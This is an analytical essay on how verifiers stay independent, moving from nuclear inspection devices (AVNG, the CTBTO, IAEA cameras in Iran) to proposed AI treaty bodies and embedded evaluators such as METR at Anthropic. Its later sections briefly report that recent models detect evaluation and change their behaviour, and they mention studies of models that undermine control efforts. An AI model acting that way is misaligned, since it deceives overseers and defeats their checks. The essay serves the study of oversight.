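The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, after new administrations in Washington and Moscow lost interest. Its final report found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from verifying such material. But neither government negotiated an agreement to use the system, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

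Russian and American laboratories continued to work on the AVNG, and a Russian weapons institute in Sarov demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how Russian operators ran the device in a secure area while American observers sat in a conference room, connected by telephone. Each afternoon the observers watched a video of the morning's work.

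To check that the video was not an old recording, the Americans handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the footage. They also telephoned requests like "smile and wave at the camera".

The Russians had made four plutonium samples for testing, and another institute had measured and sealed them. They also used an "imitator", which gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights were correct every time. The device also shut down properly when the operators opened a door, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop.

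The fourth sample had a mass of 2 kilograms and an isotope ratio of 0.10, exactly at two of the thresholds, but the published list of measurements does not include it. The demonstration therefore showed little about borderline items. All the observers were American or Russian, although it was the IAEA's inspectors who would have had to trust the lights.

### Why correct answers are not enough

A device that works correctly in every test may still contain a hidden switch, a feature that lets the host make it pass a false item. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, point out that ordinary tests cannot reveal such a switch because the testers do not know what triggers it. The switch might need only a little extra code, which MacArthur, Langner and colleagues (2001), in *The Effects of Information Barrier Requirements on the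 Trilateral Initiative*, thought would be relatively easy to hide in the large programs that analyse the data.

The AVNG's designers blocked one obvious version of this trick, in which a rigged device would give correct results in its open mode and false ones in its secure mode. The open mode showed all the data from unclassified samples on a screen, while the secure mode showed only the lights.

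The designers therefore gave the AVNG two computers. Only the control computer had information on whether an item was classified, and it could not send anything to the measurement computer, which processed every item the same way (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, *AVNG Authentication Features*, 2010). In Sarov the operators measured a sample in the open mode, then filled in the groove that marked its container as unclassified and measured it again in the secure mode.

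But the item itself could carry the trigger. The detectors have to let radiation in, so a host could in principle add a weak source to it whose gamma rays would activate the hidden code. Inspectors would not notice the unusual gamma rays, because the barrier that protects the secrets also hides the spectrum from them.

The IAEA had more reason to worry about this than the two governments did. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state is both host and inspector, so a state that cheats can expect the same treatment. The IAEA had no such deterrent because it has no plutonium stores for others to inspect. It would also have had to use devices that the host country had manufactured and certified.

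In 2001 Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task", and at a seminar in 2014 he still described it as unresolved. The final report's claim of "no technical problem" was fair for measuring plutonium without revealing secrets, but too optimistic about convincing an inspector who suspected the host.

### Designing a device that both sides can check

Devices with fewer components and features are easier to check. Kouzes and Fuller recommend a minimal operating system or none at all, and would accept an older processor if a newer one had many features that the device did not need. Inspectors should also receive the source code, rebuild the program with the original tools and compare the result with what is installed. Otherwise the device may be running a different program from the one they reviewed.

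Modern chips make equipment harder to check, because their parts are too small for anyone to inspect completely. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) uses simple analog circuits instead. In a test, the circuits distinguished highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium, but engineers have to change the components whenever they want to measure something else.

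**Reference sources** are samples whose contents the inspectors have checked independently. They show that a device can measure correctly, but not that it always will. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, called joint tests on plutonium standards "not the ideal solution" and warned that joint design had taken much too long. American and Russian experts met twice a year in the early stages and spoke every month, but high turnover during the project caused delays.

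Tamper-indicating enclosures show whether someone has opened a device since the last visit. They work best with a camera trained on the seal, because the host then has to defeat both at once. The AVNG's designers suggested putting the analysis computers in an inner box under the inspectors' seals, inside the host's own cabinet. Under joint custody, both sides also seal the spare parts, so neither can get at them alone.

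Seals can also create false confidence. Johnston and Warner, who tested security devices professionally, report in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) that they frequently found nuclear safeguards measures that looked secure but would hardly hinder a determined adversary. A secretariat should therefore pay outsiders to try to defeat its seals before it relies on them.

**Random selection** deals with the dispute over who handles the device last. The two sides design the device together, and the host builds and certifies several identical copies. The inspectors randomly pick one copy to use and others to take home and dismantle. The host can still be the last to examine the copies in private, but it must do so before it knows which ones the inspectors will use or dismantle.

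### Taking three of ten apart

Suppose a host supplies ten units, two of which it has altered, and the inspectors take three apart. There are C(10,3) = 120 ways to choose the three, and in C(8,3) = 56 of them all three are unaltered. The chance of catching at least one altered unit is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

The host gains nothing from an altered unit that stays in storage. The cheating works only if the inspectors also choose an altered unit for their measurements and fail to find the other one. The last column shows how often this happens if they use one unit.

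| Units taken apart | Chance of catching at least one altered unit | Chance that the cheating works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 38% | 16% |
| 3 | 53% | 13% |
| 4 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 78% | 9% |
| 7 | 93% | 4% |

With three units taken apart, the host is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. It cannot improve its chances of success by altering more or fewer units. Altering one unit would succeed 10 percent of the time, altering three 12.5 percent, and altering four less than 10 percent.

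Repeating the draw makes cheating much easier to catch. If the host cheats in the same way with a new batch at each visit, inspectors who take three units apart each time have a 78 percent chance of catching it by the second visit and 90 percent by the third. Repeating the draw with whole measuring systems would be expensive, so MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, suggest building the systems from small modules and drawing modules instead.

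These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered unit when they dismantle one. If they recognise each one only half the time, the 53 percent falls to about 28 percent. Inspectors would also miss a weakness in the agreed design, because all ten units would contain it and match one another.

The draw also does not protect a unit afterwards. MacArthur and colleagues stress that the unit in use and the unit taken home must both stay unchanged, which is hard to ensure for a large machine deep inside the host's territory. A host that can open a seal unnoticed could supply ten genuine units and tamper with the chosen one later.

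### Stations that the inspected states run

The CTBTO lets states run the equipment that monitors them. A host state or its contractor builds and operates each station, and the CTBTO certifies it. For example, a University of Alaska team installed a station in Antarctica that detects low-frequency sound, and the CTBTO certified it on 5 October 2026. The network will have 321 stations and is about 90 percent complete, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

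This is possible mainly because ground tremors and air samples are rarely secret, so the CTBTO does not need an information barrier. It still needs to know that a reading came from the station and that nobody has changed it since.

Stations use digital signatures to show that their data are authentic. Each station signs its data with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the host and the inspectors shared a single secret key, anyone able to check the data could also forge them. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, an early American study, therefore recommended public keys for a treaty with many members. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* added that the commands sent to stations also needed signatures.

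A signature cannot show that the sensor was measuring the right thing. According to CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, the station's own operators generate the keys. A dishonest operator could sign false readings. For instance, the host could play a recording of quiet ground into the equipment, and the station would sign it like any other data.

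The CTBTO has two defences against this. Station equipment sits in locked vaults with switches that detect intruders, and each station reports the state of its switches along with its data. Analysts also compare each station with the others (Sandia National Laboratories, *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)*, 2014). A large earthquake should appear on instruments around the world, so a station that misses it attracts attention. Inspectors using the AVNG could not have made this comparison, because only one device would have measured each container.

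The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna also gives every member both the raw data and the centre's analysis. This protects members against the secretariat as well as the host. If a government persuaded the CTBTO's head to play down an explosion, other governments could examine the same signals and object. At the OPCW, by contrast, Russia could not see the laboratories' full data on the Salisbury samples.

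### Data that never arrive

Signing data does not force anyone to send them. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a missile test near the Russian village of Nyonoksa killed seven people and released radioactive particles. Four Russian radiation stations then stopped transmitting, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) puts the number at five. The Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test.

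The first two stations to stop transmitting were in European Russia, and two in Siberia stopped after 13 August. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the outages coincided with the spread of the particles. Two Russian stations far from the cloud kept working.

Russian officials first blamed communication problems. Later, a deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business (The Moscow Times, 2019). He had a legal argument, because the treaty was not in force and the explosion was not a nuclear test.

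By 20 August two of the stations were working again, and Zerbo said that two had begun to send the missing data. Meduza suggests that Russia wanted to hide the mix of isotopes, which could have revealed how the missile was powered. The shutdown may have protected that secret for a time, but the pattern of outages gave other governments reason to think that Russia probably had something to hide.

Iran withheld camera recordings for much longer. In February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. IAEA cameras kept running at several sites, including workshops that made centrifuge parts, but Iran held on to the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. From September 2021 inspectors could replace the memory cards, which stayed in Iran under both IAEA and Iranian seals.

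The sanctions remained, and the IAEA did not get the recordings. Iran also failed to produce the memory unit of a camera destroyed in a June 2021 attack on a workshop at Karaj. A year later it removed 27 cameras. The agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made.

The joint seals would have shown whether either side had tampered with the recordings, but they gave inspectors no way to watch the recordings. An encrypted copy could instead have gone to Vienna immediately, with Iran holding one of the two keys needed to read it. Iran could still have withheld its key, but nobody in Iran could have lost or destroyed that copy.

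### When a company is the supplier

For most of its inspections, the IAEA chooses and checks its own equipment, and the host then has a chance to examine it. The IAEA buys cameras, seals and detectors from companies, and in the European Union it shares some instruments with Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate. Sharing saves money and spares plants from installing everything twice. However, the IAEA has to reach its own conclusions, so it needs data it can authenticate without relying on Euratom.

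A company brings a third set of interests. It may refuse to release the source code or chip designs that inspectors need, in order to keep them from competitors. It is not a party to the treaty, and the instruction ban does not cover its employees. Its home government may be able to pressure it or even buy it. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and for decades it sold rigged machines to governments around the world.

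Kouzes and Fuller suggest checking a supplier by anonymously buying a second copy of mass-market software and comparing it with the copy in the device. This would expose a company that had altered only the inspectors' version. It would not detect a flaw present in every customer's copy, and it cannot work for a specialised instrument that only a few organisations buy.

Random selection has the same weakness. It makes altering two units out of ten risky for a host, but it doesn't help if the company puts a hidden switch into the design of all ten. The company may also be able to add one later through a software update or a repair. The contract should therefore give inspectors the source code, let them pick units from the production line and require a new check after every change. Governments would need similar terms from chip makers if they used AI chips as monitoring devices.

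Buying from more than one company reduces the risk further. The CTBTO's training covers devices from three makers, Güralp, Nanometrics and Kinemetrics, that turn station signals into digital data (CTBTO). But these companies are based in Britain, Canada and the United States, all members of NATO, so Russia or China might not regard them as independent of one another.

At the most disputed sites, a secretariat could install instruments from companies in rival countries side by side. If a hidden switch in one instrument falsified its readings, they would no longer match the other's. The inspectors would not immediately know which reading was false, but they would know to take both instruments apart.

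## Proposed AI verification bodies and today's outside evaluators

No verification secretariat for AI exists, and governments have not agreed to create one. On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Both proposals have yet to be negotiated, so it remains undecided who would appoint, pay and protect the verifiers.

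Researchers have drafted more detailed proposals for AI verification bodies. Since October 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside AI companies under contracts that provide a small-scale test of some of the same safeguards.

### A draft treaty run by two states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely.

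The treaty would limit training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Their size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. States would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

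A Coalition Technical Body would serve as the secretariat. It would answer to an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

| | Draft AI agreement | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the head | The Council, for four years, renewable once | The Conference of all members, for four years, renewable once |
| Removing the head | The Council can "recall" the head, with no stated grounds or procedure | No written rule |
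| Employing the staff | No general rule, but the United States and China supply some inspectors and auditors | The Secretariat |
| Paying | Council members only | All members |
| Supplying equipment | The Technical Body chooses the methods and leads research on new ones, but no rule covers who makes the devices | The Secretariat brings approved equipment, which the host may check |
| Refusing inspectors | The inspected state must approve the team for a challenge inspection | States can object to names in advance, but not once the OPCW has announced an inspection |

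The Council acts by consensus, so neither power alone could recall the head, which is more protection than José Bustani had at the OPCW. But either power could block a second term, so a head who wanted one would have to please the two governments with the most computing power to inspect.

The draft's most serious weakness is its rule on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and a member does not have to recuse itself when it is the suspect. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of its own territory.

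Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the commentary presents as the model for this mechanism, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft instead requires its Council to approve each challenge inspection. Blocking one takes 31 of 41 votes at the OPCW, but only one of two under the draft. Continuous monitoring of declared facilities would not need approval each time, but challenge inspections are meant for cases such as a hidden data centre.

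The funding is also more concentrated than at any organisation described so far. With only two contributors, one must pay at least half the budget. Either could also refuse to adopt a budget.

National officials would do much of the work. Every training run in the middle band would need written approval from inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", and either side could refuse or demand changes. The two countries would also supply auditors to high-risk organisations, and every member would send a representative to the division that defines which research is banned. This is close to Nikita Khrushchev's troika plan for the UN.

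Requiring consent from both the American and Chinese inspectors makes sense for approving training runs, because a run they disagree about does not happen, which is the cautious outcome. Requiring both sides' consent for accusations has the opposite effect, because disagreement then protects the accused.

The articles on institutions and inspections contain no ban on instructions from governments, no immunity for inspectors and no access to an administrative tribunal. Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes, so negotiators could add these protections. But a ban on instructions would be hard to add, because an inspector who represents a government can hardly refuse its orders. The two Council members could amend the treaty by themselves, while the other members could only make recommendations.

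The head would have some real powers. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the training limits for 30 days without the Council's agreement. The Technical Body could also publish detailed information if its head thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. This right to publish would be unusually strong, although either Council member might try to block publication with its general veto over the body's decisions.

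### Sending everything to Washington and Beijing

Under Article X of the draft, the Technical Body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and may not filter or withhold any of it. UNMOVIC's rule on intelligence was nearly the opposite, since it could receive intelligence but not pass it on.

There is a good argument for the draft's rule. Neither power would trust a small new organisation with its security, and Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on reaching their own conclusions. If one power gained leverage over the organisation's head and had a finding softened, the other would have the same evidence and could expose the change. The CTBTO already protects itself this way by giving its raw data to every member. In Iraq, the United States could withhold some of what it collected for UNSCOM, but under the draft its main rival would also receive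 everything.

The CTBTO shares seismic and air-sampling data with all its members, while the proposed AI verification body would send much more sensitive material to two members. States would have to submit all the code and data for training runs in the middle band, and a register of the location of every large chip cluster, updated every 90 days. A French or Indian company would have to assume that the governments of its main competitors could learn a great deal about its methods.

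The register raises a more serious problem because it would reveal the location of AI hardware, which Article XII allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb as a last resort to stop superintelligence. Iran has a similar worry about telling the IAEA where its uranium is. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. The register would therefore reveal most about smaller sites.

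The rule also conflicts with other parts of the same article. The Technical Body is supposed to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret project in China, her report would be information the body had received, and the draft does not specify which rule would prevail. A tip from American intelligence agencies about a Chinese site would also go straight to Beijing, so both the engineer and the agencies might well stay silent.

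A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit. Both powers, and preferably all members, could receive measurements and inspection results, while only a few officials would know whistleblowers' names and the details of intelligence sources. Either power could still check the findings, but not every tip that led to them.

### Other designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would start by testing advanced models. Governments would then develop common safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would monitor compliance and eventually try out data centre inspections. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology, giving members a reason to value it apart from inspections.

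This gradual path poses a problem for the agency's independence. Belfield lists ten countries and the European Union as members of the network, all of them the United States or its partners. China had promised to set up an institute but was not in the network. If the institutes supplied the first inspectors, the agency would begin with staff on loan from one side, and China would have good reason to distrust it.

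Belfield's agency would also certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This is a much stronger penalty than losing a vote. But the countries that control chip exports would have to enforce the import ban, so a country that failed certification would probably suspect them of influencing the result.

Two technical reports concentrate on methods of verification rather than on the organisation that would use them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers:

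- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a state that corrupted one device or supplier would still have to defeat the others. The first three need substantial further research, while the last three need little preparation.

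Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that most other methods need years of development. An AI secretariat set up soon would therefore depend heavily on people, which makes the missing rules on hiring and immunity more urgent than for an organisation that relied on sensors.

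In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for an institution with a role like the IAEA's, combined with checks built into chips, so that countries without large data centres can keep using models that anyone can download. Those countries would have most of the votes in a conference of all states but few facilities to inspect. Reserved council seats for the leading AI countries, like those at the OPCW and the IAEA, would reduce this imbalance but give the most heavily inspected states more say.

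### Few companies and few experts

Belfield estimates that regulators could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Gomes cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent.

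This concentration makes monitoring easier, because inspectors have fewer places to watch, but it also makes capture more likely. The OPCW can lose the goodwill of one chemical company and still inspect thousands of other plants, whereas an AI inspectorate at odds with a single leading developer could become unable to monitor a large part of the field.

Experts are scarce too. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in technical documents from six AI developers. They estimate that all the top companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, of whom only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. A secretariat the size of the IAEA's safeguards department, with some 600 staff, would equal 12 percent of that total. Many inspectors would only need to count chips or read power meters, but some would have to understand unfamiliar training code well enough to notice if a company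 was hiding something in it.

People qualified to inspect AI companies have often worked with those companies' staff, or may want to in future. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has acknowledged that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' independence rules.

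Strict rules of that kind could exclude many of the best candidates, as UNMOVIC's did when it replaced UNSCOM's veterans. Some precautions would exclude fewer of them. Inspectors could sell any shares in AI companies before starting and wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. A secretariat would have to pay them during the wait, or only people with savings could afford the job.

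A limit on length of service like the OPCW's would make the problem worse. Chemical inspectors who leave after seven years can choose among many employers, while AI inspectors might get their most attractive offers only from the companies they inspected. The instruction ban would not help much, because it does not bind companies.

### Rules that go out of date

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichoks to its lists of controlled chemicals in November 2019, 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning. AI rules would become outdated much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall to about a sixth in 20 months.

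At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty begins would need only 10²² a little over four years later, which would put it below the reporting threshold. To prevent this, the draft bans research into more efficient methods. It also lets the Technical Body change the limits and the list of approved techniques, in case some of that research continues anyway.

The flexibility is necessary, but it creates opportunities for capture. A company that wants a chemical taken off the OPCW's lists must persuade governments. An AI company would only need to convince a few technical staff that its new method was safe, in a dispute that few outsiders could follow. Publishing the reasons for each change would help, except when doing so would reveal how to build a more dangerous model.

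Some of the draft's assumptions are already dated. It concentrates on training new models because, according to its commentary, the AI models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. By October 2026, METR was assessing how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. A treaty written now would also have to monitor what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues warn is much harder to verify.

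### Chips and models from the inspected side

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Because nearly all the chips come from one supply chain, a secretariat would have difficulty installing instruments from rival countries side by side, as it could at a nuclear site. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with monitoring features built into chips.

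They think external devices that both sides have vetted may be the best way to monitor chips already in use. China would then not have to trust an American chip to report on itself. But both sides would still need a manufacturer for the devices and a way to check them.

Some proposed equipment could enforce compliance as well as monitor it. The draft treaty mentions remote switches that would let the Executive Council turn off chips if inspectors could not verify compliance. Whoever controlled such a switch could shut down another country's AI services, so capturing the secretariat would bring far more power than influencing a report. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them.

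An AI inspectorate might depend on the companies it inspects for the AI models it uses to analyse evidence. Inspectors would have far more code and activity logs than people could read, so they would probably want AI models to search them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could evaluate a country's models without revealing their secrets, but say this would require favourable developments in the technology. If the best available model came from a company under inspection, the inspectors would have to trust it not to miss that company's violations.

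Unlike chemical weapons, AI models can also react to inspection. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Full access to a model's internal numbers and training records does not solve this. A company could therefore cooperate completely and still leave inspectors with a false impression.

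Inspectors could reduce their dependence on any one developer by giving the same files to models from competing developers and having people examine any cases where the results differ. They could also plant known violations in the files to see which models miss them, much as the OPCW uses control samples to test laboratories. A model that could distinguish planted cases from real ones might still behave differently on the real ones.

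### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for such access. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot judge from the model alone.

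Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

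| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Duration | Ongoing, but at Anthropic's discretion | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |

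OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement did not meet Altman's commitment.

The individual projects are still substantial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine efforts to control them or their successors. The team will look at training, testing and use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller task, a review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

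A short pilot needs a clear question, so a narrow scope is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. But the company has to agree to the question, and it knows better than the assessors where its problems are. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

How evaluators are paid is a weak point of the approach. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself said pooled or government funding would be better. METR has said in the past that it took no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it accepted free access to models and computing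 credits.

A pooled fund would work more like assessed contributions. Companies would pay according to their size, and someone else would assign evaluators to them. This would stop a company from hiring only evaluators it expected to be lenient, but a fund with five to ten contributors would still lose much of its income if the largest one left.

### What METR reported

METR's work on Anthropic shows that an evaluator can criticise the company it evaluates. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report about the dangers of AI that automates research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

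METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences between them (METR, 2026). The OPCW has never similarly explained how its draft report on Douma changed.

A harsher review from METR followed on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a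 higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Confidential access therefore made METR more critical, which is a good sign for its independence. The review was still a fairly mild test of that independence, because METR agreed with the main conclusion and the review did not require Anthropic to stop anything.

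The next report showed that a company can withhold important evidence even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

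This reason is plausible, and METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But readers cannot check whether the missing evidence supports those conclusions. Outsiders most need to see evidence when it is ambiguous, and METR found that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Redaction had mattered less earlier in the year, when METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The comparison suggests that evaluators with deeper access will learn more that they cannot publish. It does not prove that Anthropic became more secretive, because the later subject was more commercially sensitive.

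METR protected itself by keeping the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly how much it had to leave out.

### Why a contract is weaker than a treaty

Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The comparison with bank supervisors is therefore misleading, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Scher and colleagues mention similar arrangements in other American industries. Two government inspectors are stationed at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers cannot slaughter animals without an inspector on site. Anthropic, by contrast, can train a model without METR present. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also asked whether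 Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

States can leave treaties too, but less quietly. A member withdrawing from the Chemical Weapons Convention must give 90 days' notice to all the other members and the UN Security Council. Iran shut inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites, but its legal duties continued and the IAEA's Board could report it. A company that lets an evaluator's contract expire may not have broken any promise.

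Evaluators working under contract also lack the immunity that protects OPCW and IAEA inspectors. An evaluator who publishes something the company considers confidential could be sued, and a court could order her to hand over her notes. The ban on government pressure does not cover her either.

The main advantage of contracts is speed. METR had a team inside Anthropic about a month after the company's pledge, while the test ban treaty has not entered into force after 30 years. Evaluators can also renegotiate their terms after each pilot, and Anthropic has given METR deeper access than many governments would allow a foreign inspector. The companies could strengthen these arrangements by guaranteeing a minimum contract length, giving several months' notice before ending a contract, and letting evaluators explain publicly why they left.

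Even a much better contract would bind only the company that signed it and would do little to reassure a rival government. Chinese officials have no strong reason to rely on an American nonprofit's report about an American company, especially after the company has removed much of the evidence. American officials would be just as sceptical of a Chinese evaluator working under the same terms in Beijing.
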